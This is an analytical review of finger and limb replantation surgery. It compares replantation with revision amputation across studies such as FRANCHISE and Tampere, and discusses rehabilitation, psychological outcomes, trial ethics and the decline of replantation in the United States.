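Rönkkö and colleagues found no robust evidence for or against most of the centres' routines, so some may be unnecessary. Bregman and Nicholson cite a review in which surgeons saved only 9% of replanted fingers that developed circulation problems. The review argued that monitoring a single replanted finger in hospital for more than 24 hours was not worth the cost. Surgeons in Ningbo saved half of such fingers, at least in part, so the value of longer monitoring probably depends on the hospital.

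Many patients have another operation at four to six months. The surgeon may free a stuck tendon, release a stiff joint, reset a badly healed bone or treat a painful nerve ending, and the patient then needs more therapy. Sometimes the surgeon plans a second operation from the start. *Staged Tendon Repair to Improve Range of Motion in Tamai Zone 4 Replantation* describes a 23-year-old man whose ring finger was torn off at the middle joint. The surgeon restored the blood supply in a 6.5-hour operation but left the bending tendons and the nerves unrepaired. The patient exercised for about four months to loosen the finger, and a month later had a second operation to reconstruct the nerves and insert a silicone rod, which keeps a channel open for a new tendon.

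Estimates of time off work vary widely. Urbaniak's patients returned to work after an average of 2.3 months. Rönkkö and colleagues cite a Finnish study of crush injuries in which the median sick leave was 115 days. In Zhu's study, according to Thibedeau and colleagues, patients took an average of 12 weeks off after replantation and 3 weeks after revision amputation. El-Diwany's two groups in Canada averaged 15.3 and 16.5 weeks, which was not a significant difference.

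Most of the disagreement is about the amputation patients, who stayed off work about five times as long in Canada as in China. Slower healing is unlikely to account for a gap that large. Thibedeau and colleagues suggest that jobs, social support and employment rules may explain it. More of the Canadian amputation patients also had workers' compensation claims. Sick leave is therefore an imperfect measure of recovery, but it is still a real loss to the patient. *Cost-effectiveness of Finger Replantation Compared With Revision Amputation* found that replantation was less likely to be worth its cost for a single finger than for several. Its results were sensitive to time off work and wages, while the direct cost of complications made little difference.

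### Psychological outcomes

The injury and treatment can also affect a patient's mental health. Mastellone, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological outcomes following digital replantation and revascularization*, found 19 studies published between 2015 and 2025 that reported any psychological result. In one, 46% of 96 replantation patients met a questionnaire's criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder seven days after surgery. The disorder by definition lasts more than a month, so this result is better read as a measure of early distress. Another study followed 39 adults after surgery for hand or arm amputations. At some point 69% screened positive, and the median time to a first positive result was 10 months. Surgeons who stopped following these patients at six months would have missed at least half of these cases.

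Patients' mental health is better in the long term. A study of 36 replantation patients, with a median follow-up of about six years, found that their mental health was similar to the general population's, although those with a neuroma reported worse well-being. Failed replantation seems to make coping harder. Among 1,986 patients, 2.7% of those whose replantation failed were diagnosed with adjustment disorder (severe difficulty coping with a stressful event), compared with under 1% of the rest. But patients also experience distress after revision amputation. In an international study that Mastellone and colleagues cite, psychological recovery took up to four years after revision amputation and less time after replantation. None of the 19 studies reported how many patients were referred for psychological care.

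### Does endurance predict function?

In their 1964 report on the first replanted arms, Malt and McKhann told surgeons to ask whether the patient could "bear hospitalization and multiple operations with equanimity". A patient who cannot keep up with rehabilitation may end up with a worse hand, which could give a surgeon grounds to refuse to operate. Even a patient who does every exercise and recovers well gives up months to do it, but patients can weigh that sacrifice for themselves.

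The demands of rehabilitation are well documented, but there is much less evidence that enduring them predicts function. The Athens patient whose hand was useless had not followed the rehabilitation programme. Clean cuts through the palm gave Daoutis and colleagues some of their best results, so the missed rehabilitation is a plausible explanation for the poor outcome. But this is one patient, and the paper doesn't say why the patient stopped. It may have been because the hand was not improving.

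Larger studies also leave the cause unclear. Bregman and Nicholson report that patients who start moving a replanted finger within 14 days regain significantly more movement, but early exercise requires a sound repair, so these patients may have had better prospects from the start. Mastellone and colleagues cite a review of 3,315 patients in which depression was associated with worse pain, weaker grip and less movement. Depression can make exercise harder, but living with a painful hand can also cause depression.

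A randomized trial could separate the effect of early exercise from that of the quality of the repair. The University of Oslo's *Early Active Finger Exercises in Replanted Fingers* was designed to assign 42 patients either to start exercises five to seven days after surgery or to wait until the bone had healed. It excludes anyone who cannot attend the planned check-ups. That makes sense for a trial, but we would learn little from the results about the patients who surgeons worry won't persevere.

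Other patient characteristics predict survival better than they predict function. Bregman and Nicholson cite an analysis of more than 11,700 replantations in which failure was associated with psychotic disorders, poor circulation in the limbs, depression, obesity, alcohol abuse and smoking, among other conditions. The risk rose significantly in patients with three or more. Mastellone and colleagues describe a study of 102 patients in which anxiety before the injury independently predicted failure. Joining two arteries instead of one improved survival specifically in the anxious patients, so a surgeon can do that instead of turning them away. Hospitals may also be able to provide support. Bregman and Nicholson cite evidence that encouraging psychological suggestions improved patients' mood and overall function, though researchers have not studied social support much.

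### Who decides, and how quickly

Surgeons may be poor judges of who will cope. Thibedeau and colleagues found that, among surgeons willing to replant an index finger, 97% would still operate if the patient were a musician, 80% if the patient were unemployed, and 64% if the patient were a manual labourer. The usual reason given for the last figure is that labourers need to get back to work quickly. A particular labourer may need to, but the surgeon can ask. Thibedeau and colleagues point out that a patient's occupation does not change whether the finger survives or how well it works. Their survey didn't test whether surgeons can predict who will keep up with therapy.

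Leaving the choice to the patient is also difficult, because the patient has only hours to make it. The accepted limits for a severed finger without blood are 6 to 12 hours if it is warm and 12 to 24 if it is cooled, and the journey to a specialist hospital uses up some of that time. Bregman and Nicholson question how far someone who has just lost a finger can make "an informed and rational decision". They advise surgeons to ask what the patient expects, correct any unrealistic expectations, and consider including the people who will look after the patient at home. They also want surgeons to explain before the first operation that more may follow. It is also useful to ask whether the patient would accept a finger that works poorly. *Proximal interphalangeal replantation with arthrodesis facilitates favorable esthetics and functional outcome* cites advice to choose revision amputation if the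 answer is no and the bone or joint is damaged at or below the middle joint.

Some surgeons refrigerate a finger that arrives in the evening and replant it the next morning. Bregman and Nicholson cite a study in which these fingers survived and worked as well as those replanted immediately. The aim was to make the surgeons' schedules easier, but the delay could also give the patient a night to think and talk to their family.

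## Replantation compared with amputation

Two large studies have used patients' own scores to compare replantation with revision amputation. FRANCHISE, in the United States and Asia, found a small advantage for replantation, while a study at Tampere in Finland found none.

### What the scores mean

According to *Concurrent validity study of QuickDASH with respect to DASH*, the DASH has 23 items about activities and 7 about symptoms. Patients answer each one on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and must answer at least 27 of the 30. The average answer gives the score:

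DASH score = (average answer − 1) × 25

Moving one answer by one step changes the score by about 0.8 points, so a difference of 10 points equals 12 steps, for example 12 tasks that are mildly difficult instead of easy. The general population averages 5 to 20 points, depending on age, so a score of 10 is unremarkable.

The DASH covers both arms together, so someone who can no longer turn a key with the injured hand, but does it easily with the other, may report no difficulty. Maia, de Moraes and colleagues (2016) point out in *Minimal important difference after hand surgery* that the MHQ rates each hand separately. Yoon, Kaur and colleagues (2020) tested both questionnaires on 242 FRANCHISE patients and recommended either. They found the SF-36, a general health questionnaire, much less suitable for finger injuries.

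A difference in scores can be real and still be too small for patients to care about. The minimum important difference is the smallest difference that matters to them. To estimate it, Maia and colleagues had 50 patients in São Paulo fill in the MHQ and DASH questionnaires before hand surgery and three months afterwards, and rate their satisfaction each time. They looked for the change in score that best separated patients whose satisfaction had clearly improved from the rest. It was 14.7 points for the MHQ, and either 15.4 or 18.8 for the DASH, depending on how they defined a clear improvement.

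Most of these patients had conditions such as trapped nerves, cysts and broken bones, so the figures may not apply to amputations. Pyörny and colleagues, who ran the Tampere study, use an older estimate of 10 points for the DASH, with a plausible range of 7 to 14. Whichever figure is right, it describes a change in one person, so an average difference of 4 points could mean that everybody gains 4, which nobody notices, or that four patients in ten gain 10 and the others gain nothing.

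### A small advantage in FRANCHISE

FRANCHISE (Finger Replantation and Amputation Challenges in Assessing Impairment, Satisfaction, and Effectiveness) included 338 adults at 19 hospitals, all at least a year after treatment. After adjustment for differences between the groups, replantation patients scored 5.93 points better than amputation patients on the MHQ (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 10.82) and 4.29 points better on the DASH (0.12 to 8.45).

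Chance alone is unlikely to explain either result. But 4.29 points is only about five one-step changes across the whole DASH, and even the top of the interval is below the 10 points that Pyörny and colleagues consider important.

The advantage was much larger for the worst injuries. Among patients who had lost three or more digits including the thumb, the average DASH score was 22 after replantation and 42 after revision amputation. The nine-hole peg test took patients 46 seconds after replantation and 81 seconds after amputation. A hand that has lost its thumb and most of its fingers has little left to pinch with, so even stiff replanted fingers are useful.

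When three or more fingers were lost but the thumb was intact, the MHQ scores were 69 and 65, a difference that could be due to chance. For a single finger cut beyond the middle joint, the stump had finer feeling than the replanted finger. Patients could tell two points apart at 6 millimetres on a stump and at 8 on a replanted fingertip. The FRANCHISE investigators still recommended replanting such fingers because of the patients' own scores, but this seems to rest on differences as small as a DASH score of 6 against 9.

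*Assessment of Tree-Based Statistical Learning to Estimate Optimal Personalized Treatment Decision Rules* (Speth, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the 185 FRANCHISE patients who had complete data. It used a program that grouped patients by age and injury and estimated how each group would have fared with either treatment. The better treatment depended on the goal. For dexterity and pain, the estimated results were better with replantation for all patients. For strength, they were better with revision amputation for patients aged 42 or under who had lost one finger, and with replantation for the rest.

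When outcomes were judged by patients' own ratings, which combined the MHQ and DASH, the program favoured revision amputation for injuries to the dominant hand, although surgeons usually try harder to save fingers on that hand. Speth and colleagues suspect that a stiff finger gets in the way more on the hand a person uses most.

These rules are sensitive to how missing data are handled. When Speth and colleagues filled in the missing data statistically and included all 338 patients, the rule for strength changed to revision amputation for anyone aged 73 or under who had lost up to three fingers, but the rule about the dominant hand remained.

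The advantage also looks small when economists convert it into years of healthy life. *Cost-effectiveness of Finger Replantation Compared With Revision Amputation* rates the health of FRANCHISE patients on a scale where 1 is full health. Replantation patients scored 0.01 to 0.08 higher, depending on the injury, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For a single finger, the lifetime gain was about 0.3 years of full health, at an extra cost of about $29,000, including wages lost during 120 days off work instead of 50. For injuries to several fingers but not the thumb, the gain was 1.7 years at about the same extra cost. The ratings come from the SF-36, the questionnaire that Yoon and colleagues found least suitable for this injury, so the true gains could be larger or smaller.

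### No advantage in Tampere

Surgeons at Tampere University Hospital performed replantation whenever they could for injuries to the thumb or to two or more digits. Pyörny and colleagues surveyed 254 of these patients an average of seven to eight years later. The replantation group had 171 people, including 27 in whom only some of the replanted tissue had survived. The amputation group had 83 people, of whom 58 had never had a replantation, usually because the severed part was too badly damaged, and 25 had lost everything the surgeons replanted.

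Replantation was not associated with a better DASH score. The odds of a worse score after revision amputation were 0.82 times the odds after replantation (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.33). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the estimate slightly favours amputation but is compatible with a modest advantage for either treatment. Replantation was also not associated with better quality of life, less trouble with cold or a better-looking hand.

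Patients in the replantation group were missing a median of four joints before treatment and zero afterwards, while the median in the amputation group stayed at three. DASH scores correlated more strongly with the number of joints lost in the accident (0.32) than with the number still missing after treatment (0.17).

In this count, a joint is missing if it was cut off and did not survive replantation. The count is therefore another measure of survival, and a patient with no missing joints can still have several that barely bend. Pyörny and colleagues stress that the replantation patients were not doing badly. Most people in both groups reported little or no disability, so there was less for replantation to improve than surgeons had assumed.

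### Why the two studies disagree

| | FRANCHISE | Tampere |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 338 | 254 |
| Hospitals | 19, in the United States and Asia | 1, in Finland |
| Injuries | One or more digits, often a single finger | A thumb, or two or more digits |
| Failed replantations | Not in the replantation group | Counted as amputations |
| DASH result | 4.29 points better after replantation | No association with replantation |

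The results conflict less than they seem to. Pyörny and colleagues calculated that a study would need 35 patients in each group to detect a 10-point difference on the DASH. By the same formula, a study would need about 190 in each group to detect the 4.29-point advantage in FRANCHISE. With 171 and 83 patients, the Tampere study had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting an advantage that small.

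The injuries also differed. As Pyörny and colleagues note, FRANCHISE showed no benefit from replanting a thumb alone or two digits. Of the 254 Tampere patients, 158 (62%) had one of those injuries, so the two studies agree for most of them. The large benefit in FRANCHISE was for hands that had lost the thumb and at least two fingers, and Tampere had too few of these to compare separately.

Neither study assigned treatments at random. In the subset that Speth and colleagues analysed, American hospitals treated 28% of the amputation patients but 9% of the replantation patients. Their statistical adjustment did not balance the groups for country, age or number of fingers lost. If people in the United States and Asia feel differently about a missing finger, as Chen and colleagues suggested in 1981, some of the apparent benefit of replantation could be due to differences between countries.

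In Tampere the choice depended mostly on the state of the severed part, which is a better basis for comparison than a surgeon's preference. But an accident that destroys a finger often damages the rest of the hand. Crush injuries made up 23% of the amputation group and 11% of the replantation group. That difference should have made replantation look better, and Pyörny and colleagues adjusted for it.

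Both studies handled failed replantations in a way that favours replantation. Patients choose an attempt that may fail, but FRANCHISE compared only successful replantations with amputations, and Tampere counted 25 failed replantations as amputations. Mastellone and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which patients with a successful replantation had better mood, sleep and hand function than people who had lost a finger after a failed replantation or had the wound closed with a flap. If failed replantations have worse outcomes than ordinary amputations, including them made Tampere's amputation group look worse, and the study still found no advantage for replantation.

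The DASH may also be too insensitive to measure finger function. Half of the patients in Speth's subset scored 5.8 or less, whichever treatment they had. Someone with a score that low cannot improve by 10 points, so the DASH could not have shown an important advantage for these patients. Pyörny and colleagues acknowledge this possible problem, but argue that 28 of the 30 items reflect disability in the hand and that the scores match physical tests well. The small difference on the MHQ in FRANCHISE supports their argument, although the MHQ also covers the hand's appearance.

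### Thumbs, pain and grip

Pooling more studies gives a clearer result for thumbs. Stone, Shah and colleagues combined 12 retrospective studies, with 717 replantation patients and 1,046 amputation patients, in *Comparing digital replantation versus revision amputation patient reported outcomes* (2021). Patients with a replanted thumb scored 11.88 points better on the MHQ than those with an amputated thumb, a difference the researchers thought might matter to patients. For other single fingers, the advantage of replantation was 5.31 points on the MHQ and 5.16 on the DASH, which they thought was probably too small to matter.

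Stone and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality for thumbs and very low for other fingers. They want studies in other populations before anyone assumes that the results apply more widely, because almost 88% of the patients in their pooled analysis came from Asian populations. The estimate for thumbs is still the best reason to doubt that Tampere's overall result applies to every injury. Pyörny and colleagues themselves acknowledge that people who lose a thumb close to its base might benefit from replantation.

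A total score can also hide differences that matter to a particular patient. Bott and colleagues, the Tübingen surgeons whose replantations often failed, also compared the patients who came back for a check-up. Median DASH scores were not meaningfully different, at 13.33 after successful replantation and 14.76 after amputation, but the replantation patients had significantly less pain, both at rest and when using the hand.

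This has a plausible mechanism. A surgeon who replants a finger joins its nerves, so the regrowing fibres have a path to follow, whereas a nerve that ends in a stump is more likely to form a neuroma. In the earlier studies that *Cost-effectiveness of Finger Replantation Compared With Revision Amputation* draws on, 6.4% of patients needed surgery for a neuroma after revision amputation and 3.0% after replantation, which fits this explanation. Median pain scores in Speth's subset were 15 out of 100 after amputation and 5 after replantation, although that difference could be due to chance.

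In Tübingen, people with a replanted finger had 79% of the grip strength of their other hand, and people with an amputated finger had 88%. For thumbs the order reversed, with 92% after replantation and 66% after amputation. Only 34 patients took this test and neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern fits the surgeons' long-standing preference for replanting thumbs. Fewer than half of the hospital's amputation patients returned for examination, so those with the most or the least trouble may be missing from the results.

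### Toes in place of fingers

After closing the stump, surgeons can move one of the patient's toes to the hand, joining its bone, tendons, vessels and nerves much as they would for a replanted finger. Lo and Wei, in *Toe Transfers Outperform Replantation after Digit Amputations*, compared 75 patients who received 126 toes at Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan with 52 FRANCHISE patients who had 96 digits replanted there. The adjusted MHQ scores were 75.7 after toe transfer and 55.0 after replantation. The gap was larger for more severe injuries.

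This difference of almost 21 points exceeds every estimate of how large a difference must be to matter to patients, including the São Paulo estimate of 14.7 points. According to the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Toe Transfer Surgery May Improve Outcomes After Finger Amputation*, the researchers assessed patients at least five years after surgery and found their foot function similar to the general population's.

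A transplanted toe has advantages over a replanted finger. The surgeon can choose the day, prepare the hand first and work with tissue that no saw or press has damaged. But the transplant patients had chosen a major elective operation after living without a finger, so they were probably healthier and more determined than the average emergency patient. They could also compare the new digit with a stump, while replantation patients compare theirs with the original finger, and this may have led the transplant patients to give higher scores.

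The study comes from one of the world's most experienced hospitals for this operation, so others may not get the same results. Still, it weakens the argument that surgeons should replant every finger that might survive because the patient will never get another chance. Some patients can later have a lost finger replaced with one of their own toes. Six of the Tampere patients had toe transfers.

### Saving or amputating a leg

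A larger study, known as LEAP, compared reconstruction with amputation for badly injured legs. Bosse, MacKenzie and colleagues (2002) followed 569 patients from eight American trauma centres and reported the results in *An Analysis of Outcomes of Reconstruction or Amputation of Leg-Threatening Injuries*. The researchers had expected amputation to give better results.

LEAP was prospective, though not randomised. The researchers enrolled patients before they left hospital, recorded each injury in detail and saw the patients four times over the next two years. A study that contacts people years later, like FRANCHISE or Tampere, has to get much of this information from old records. Bosse and colleagues also kept 13 patients in the reconstruction group even though surgeons amputated their legs more than three months after the injury, which makes the result more useful to someone choosing a treatment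 at the start.

Patients rated their health on the Sickness Impact Profile, which has 136 statements about limits on daily life and is scored from 0 (best) to 100. After two years, the average was 12.6 in the amputation group and 11.8 in the reconstruction group, and a difference of less than two points means little. Both averages were above 10, the threshold for severe disability, while the general population averages 2 to 3. About half of each group had returned to work. After reconstruction, 47.6% of patients were readmitted to hospital for a complication, compared with 33.9% after amputation.

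Poverty, little schooling, weak social support and low confidence in one's own recovery all predicted a worse score, whichever treatment the patient had. These factors seem to have mattered more than the surgeon's choice of treatment.

LEAP supports the Tampere result only indirectly. Most of the legs were still attached when the patient reached hospital, and an artificial leg replaces a larger share of the lost function than an artificial finger does. But LEAP shows that a careful prospective study can also find little difference between saving a limb and removing it.

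### Patients who would do it again

Mattiassich and colleagues' study of 16 Austrian patients with a replanted hand or arm challenges all this. The patients' average DASH score was 41, far worse than in the finger studies, yet all of them would have the replantation again and none wanted the limb removed.

One was a 56-year-old man who had lost his right arm when a cable wrapped around it. Surgeons replanted it in five and a half hours. He developed nerve pain that needed opioids, and after months of therapy he still could not bend his fingers, so surgeons moved a muscle from his thigh to bend them. Six years after the accident, he had almost normal feeling in the fingers and could grasp things but had not been able to return to work. He was fairly satisfied and would choose replantation again.

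Bueno, Nevado-Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Outcomes in Upper Limb Replantation*, reviewed a decade of studies and concluded that patients are often more satisfied than their measured function would suggest. Some of the surgeons they cite think this is because replantation keeps the body whole. They found the studies hard to compare because so many different scales were used. They also mistook one of the most common scales, a score for cold intolerance, for a questionnaire about coping with stress.

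People also adapt to stumps, so a fair comparison requires asking replantation and amputation patients the same question. El-Diwany's small Canadian study did this, and its result favoured replantation. This is some evidence that patients value a replanted finger for reasons that questionnaires about function don't measure.

The DASH may miss differences in how well the injured arm itself works. A second Tampere study, *Patient-reported significant disability after major traumatic upper extremity amputation* (Pyörny, Karelson and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 20 people with a replanted hand or arm and 11 with an amputation. The median DASH scores were nearly the same, at 30 after replantation and 33 after amputation. But when participants rated the function of the injured arm from 0 to 10, the medians were 6 after replantation and 1 after amputation.

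One explanation is that people who lose an arm learn to do most things with the other one. They may then report no more disability than people with a weak replanted arm, even though they can do almost nothing with the injured side. Those with the replanted arm might still reasonably be glad to have kept it.

The samples are too small to rely on, and the two groups differed in level of injury. Six of the 11 amputations were at or above the elbow, compared with four of the 20 replantations. Among people injured below the elbow, the five with amputations had a better median DASH score than the replantation patients (10 against 30) and rated the function of the arm higher (8 against 6). Any advantage of replantation in this study came from people injured at or above the elbow.

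### The dispute over a randomised trial

A randomised trial would remove most of these difficulties, because chance would decide who had which treatment. Nobody appears to have run one. *Cost-effectiveness of Finger Replantation Compared With Revision Amputation* attributes this to "ethical reasons".

Doctors usually consider it acceptable to randomise patients only when they do not know which treatment is better, and most surgeons have believed that replantation is better for a thumb or several fingers. Half of the patients in a trial would lose a finger that surgeons might have saved, and nobody could reverse that if the trial favoured replantation. Patients would also have to agree to take part within hours of the accident.

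Pyörny and colleagues argue that replantation became standard practice before there was evidence that it helped patients, because surgeons could keep fingers alive and assumed that patients would be better off. If the benefit is uncertain, a trial does not deny anyone a treatment that doctors know to be better. Without a trial, hospitals will keep putting patients through a long operation and months of therapy for a benefit that may not exist. Pyörny and colleagues say that surgeons cannot justify replanting fingers at all unless a proper trial shows a benefit for at least some injuries.

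Randomising patients with the worst injuries would be hard to defend, even though the evidence is weak, because FRANCHISE showed a 20-point difference for hands that had lost the thumb and at least two fingers. The case for a trial is much stronger for a single finger. Canadian surgeons split 55% to 45% on whether to replant one, so a patient's treatment in Canada already depends on who is on duty.

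A trial would also need many patients. Tampere saw about 30 a year who were eligible for its study. If all of them agreed to take part, it would take the hospital a little over two years to recruit the 70 it needed to detect a 10-point difference on the DASH. Recruiting enough to detect a 4.29-point difference would take more than 12 years, so that trial would need several hospitals.

Tampere University Hospital has already begun to randomise people with finger amputations to answer a different question. *Operative Treatment vs Treatment With Semi-occlusive Dressing for Single Finger Amputations (FINACT)* has a planned enrolment of 252 adults. Half will have an operation of the surgeon's choice, such as closing the stump or covering it with a skin flap, and half will have a film dressing that lets the wound heal by itself. The patients will score their own hands after a year. The trial's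 description does not mention replantation.

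## Fewer attempts and lower survival in the United States

Surgeons in the United States began to attempt fewer replantations well before FRANCHISE or the Tampere study. *Disappearing Digits* (2018), which draws on three national databases, estimates that surgeons performed 930 replantations in 2001 and 445 in 2011, a fall of more than half. Safer workplaces don't explain the decline, because although finger amputations at work dropped by 40% between 2000 and 2010, the total for all causes went from 26,668 to 24,215, a difference that could be due to chance.

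The decline continued in the next decade. Habarth-Morales, Lemdani and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Hand and Digit Traumatic Amputations and Replantations Over a Decade*, counted 72,744 finger amputations between 2010 and 2019. Surgeons attempted to replant 8,485 of them. The share they attempted fell over those years, and this time the number of amputations fell too.

### Survival in the United States and Asia

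American surgeons also seem to save a smaller share of the fingers they do replant. *Predictors of Digit Survival following Replantation* (Shaterian, Rajaii and colleagues, 2018) pooled 32 studies of more than 6,000 completely severed fingers. *50+ years of replantation surgery experience* grouped the studies by country. Survival ranged from 48 to 86% in the American studies and from 68 to 97% in those from China, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and India.

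The 68% at the low end of the Asian range is probably misleading, because it appears to come from a small Taiwanese group whose fingers had gone more than 24 hours without blood. The next lowest Asian figure is 75%. The 97% is also unusual, because it is for fingers severed at or near the last joint.

The American results got worse over time. Four studies published between 1985 and 1994 reported survival of 69 to 86%, and four published between 2003 and 2014 reported 48 to 73%. One of the later ones, *Digit replantation*, found that 69 of 121 fingers (57%) survived at two academic trauma centres. But there are only eight studies, and seven come from university hospitals, which may not be typical.

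Two teams used the same national database of hospital stays and found conflicting trends in survival. Hustedt, Bohl and colleagues, in *The Effect of Decentralization in Digital Replantation*, report that success fell from 74.5% in 2004–06 to 65.7% in 2010–12. Cho, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Finger Replantation Optimization Study (FRONT)*, found that from 2001 to 2014 success held steady at 82.9% for thumbs and rose from 76.1% to 82.4% for fingers. Cho's team included only adults who had lost a single digit, while Hustedt's included all amputation injuries, which may explain some of the disagreement. The fall in attempts is therefore much better established than the fall in survival.

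### Why surgeons attempt fewer replantations

Surgeons may be attempting fewer replantations because they learned how badly many replanted fingers work. Vosbikian (2024), in *Finger Replantation*, has "no doubt" that surgeons now consider fewer injuries suitable for replantation, partly because of the move to patient-reported outcomes. *Disappearing Digits* suggests more cautiously that "evolving clinical decision-making may be responsible". Neither tested the idea. The national databases record what surgeons did, but not why, or how well the finger worked afterwards.

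The timing doesn't fit especially well either. Urbaniak's warning about stiff single fingers dates from 1985, long before the recorded fall. FRANCHISE came out in 2019, long after the fall began, and its results slightly favoured replantation. Cho and colleagues found that attempts fell for thumbs as well as fingers. Surgeons who were turning down operations because of poor function should have kept replanting thumbs, where the functional case is strongest. The evidence does not show that judging replantation by function caused the decline, though knowledge of poor results may well have discouraged some surgeons from replanting single fingers.

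Lost practice would affect thumbs and fingers alike. *50+ years of replantation surgery experience* describes a cycle in which surgeons who rarely replant get worse results, lose confidence, attempt fewer replantations and so get even less practice. Hustedt and colleagues report that the share of surgeons who did more than five replantations a year fell from 14.4% in 1998–2000 to 2.6% in 2007–09. *The Learning Curve in Digital Replant Surgery* cites a survey in which only 56% of American hand surgeons performed replantations, and most of those did fewer than five a year.

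Figures from a hospital in Suzhou, China, suggest how much practice can matter. In *Development and validation of a nomogram predicting the risk of necrosis*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 1,344 patients with replanted fingertips. Replantation failed in 108 of the 312 patients (35%) whose surgeon had done fewer than 50 finger replantations, and in 55 of the 1,032 (5%) whose surgeon had done more. Patients weren't randomly assigned to surgeons, but the gap is very large. An American surgeon who does fewer than five a year would need more than a decade to reach 50. A cycle of fewer attempts and less practice can keep a decline going, but something else has to start it.

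Low pay could explain why surgeons attempt fewer replantations. In a survey described in Healio's *Number of microsurgery procedures in decline, particularly replantations* (2006), most hand surgeons blamed low pay, busy schedules of planned operations and low confidence in their own microsurgery. American insurers pay surgeons by units of work, and harder operations count for more units. *50+ years of replantation surgery experience* cites an analysis by Hooper and colleagues in which a surgeon earned $78 per unit for replantation, $108 for revision amputation and $116 for releasing a trigger finger, a short operation on a catching tendon. Hospitals had the opposite incentive, since they earned nearly $38,000 more from a replantation than from a revision amputation.

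Patients with private insurance were also about twice as likely to get a replantation as those with Medicare or Medicaid, the main public programmes. Age may explain part of this difference, which weakens the evidence that pay matters, because most people on Medicare are over 65 and surgeons are warier of replanting fingers in older patients. Low pay also explains why surgeons do few replantations better than it explains why they do fewer than before. The gap in pay would have to have widened to explain the decline, and Hooper's data begin only in 2009.

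Some patients never see a surgeon who could replant the finger. About half of the top-level (level I) trauma centres in the United States offer replantation, as do about a quarter of level II centres. Even hospitals that offer it may not have a microsurgeon on call when a patient arrives. The cases are also spread thinly across hospitals. *Pointing a Finger at Hospital Volume* (Reavey, Muresan and colleagues, 2015) found that 556 hospitals in a national sample had replanted at least one digit between 2000 and 2010, and 60% of them averaged one a year.

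These causes probably reinforce one another, and no study has measured how much each contributes. Pay, practice and availability are better explanations than concern about function in one respect, because they would reduce attempts on thumbs as much as on other digits.

### Would fewer, busier hospitals help?

Many surgeons want to send patients with severed fingers to a small number of specialist centres. In Reavey's data, success was 82% at hospitals that did more than ten replantations a year, 74% at those that did five to ten and 61% at those that did fewer than five. *Annual Hospital Volume and Success of Digital Replantation*, which covers five states from 2008 to 2012, also found better results at busier hospitals, although a hospital needed only three replantations a year to reach a 70% success rate. Hustedt and colleagues also considered how often each surgeon operated. Busy surgeons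 at busy hospitals succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 72.1% for less busy surgeons at less busy hospitals.

Cho and colleagues disagree, concluding that concentrating cases "is not the solution" to the decline in attempts. They found that neither the number of cases nor the type of hospital predicted success. More patients were already going to urban teaching hospitals, where they were more than twice as likely to get a replantation, but the attempt rate fell there too.

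Some local results also count against centralisation. A Taiwanese study found lower success at busy hospitals but higher success among busy surgeons. Bregman and Nicholson describe a hospital in the American hand trauma network that replanted 101 digits and hands in 17 years, with a success rate of 32.9%. They also point out that sending every case to a few centres leaves surgeons and nurses elsewhere with no chance to learn. Specialist centres need several skilled surgeons to cover every night, and each extra surgeon reduces the practice the others get.

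The case that centralisation would improve survival is stronger than the case that it would increase attempts. Practice plausibly makes surgeons better at joining tiny vessels, and most of the studies support this. But some of the busy hospitals' advantage may come from the patients they receive, since a local doctor is more likely to transfer someone whose finger looks worth saving. Moving patients also won't make surgeons more willing to operate if the pay is poor and the operation takes all night.

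### Success per attempt and success per injury

A hospital that turns down difficult cases can raise its success rate and still help fewer people. In a hypothetical example, 100 people each lose a finger, and a hospital chooses between two policies. Under policy A, surgeons attempt most replantations, and under policy B, they attempt only the most promising.

| Invented example | Policy A | Policy B |
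|---|---|---|
| Amputations | 100 | 100 |
| Replantations attempted | 80 | 40 |
| Fingers that survive | 64 (80% of attempts) | 36 (90% of attempts) |
| Useful fingers | 40 (50% of attempts) | 30 (75% of attempts) |

Policy B has a higher survival rate and a higher rate of useful results per attempt, but it gives ten fewer people a useful replanted finger. Both rates leave out the people whom surgeons turned away, so the hospital would miss this difference even if it measured function instead of survival. To see it, the hospital has to divide the number of useful results by all 100 injuries.

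That doesn't make A the better policy. If its 80 attempts include the 40 that B would have made, the 40 extra attempts produce ten useful fingers. The other 30 people go through the operation, and many of them through months of therapy, for a finger that dies or is no use. Whether ten useful fingers are worth that depends on how these 40 people would have managed with a stump. B looks better if most would have managed well, as Pyörny and colleagues found in Tampere, but A is probably better if the injuries are to thumbs.

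A hospital may not have to choose between attempting more replantations and succeeding more often. In Hustedt's data, busy surgeons at busy hospitals attempted replantation for 21.5% of amputation injuries, compared with 11.0% for less busy surgeons at less busy hospitals. Multiplying each attempt rate by its success rate gives about 20 successful replantations per 100 injuries for the busy group and 8 for the other. The busy surgeons refused less often, so selective refusal can't be the whole reason for their better results. But Hustedt and colleagues counted a replantation as a success if no revision amputation followed, so their data don't show how many of those 20 fingers were useful.

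### Survival as a measure of the vessel repair

Researchers have continued to use survival as a measure. Li and colleagues used it in Suzhou in 2026, and so did Jaafar, Obeida and colleagues (2026) in *Major limb replantation*, a review of 1,107 patients who had lost a limb at or above the wrist or ankle. The overall success rate was 68%. It was 85% after clean cuts, 55% when the limb had been torn off and 45% after crushing. Jaafar, Obeida and colleagues write that replantation aims to restore form and function, but they left out studies of long-term results, so their success rate describes little more than whether the limb survived. They also relied on published case series, and surgeons may be keener to publish their successes, so the true rate could be lower.

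Survival is the right measure for some questions. It depends mainly on blood flow, so it directly tests the vessel repair. Shaterian and colleagues found that 84.2% of fingers survived when surgeons joined one artery and 90.0% when they joined two. The rates were 73% with one vein and 92.3% with two. Part of the difference may arise because a cleanly cut finger has more vessels fit to join, but the figures can still help a surgeon decide whether to look for another vein, and survival is known within weeks.

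A DASH score would be a poor substitute. By the time a patient can usefully fill in the questionnaire, the answers also depend on nerves, tendons, therapy and the patient's job. A better vein repair might raise survival by ten percentage points and hardly change the average score among the survivors. Researchers would need far more patients to detect the benefit and would have to wait a year or more for the result.

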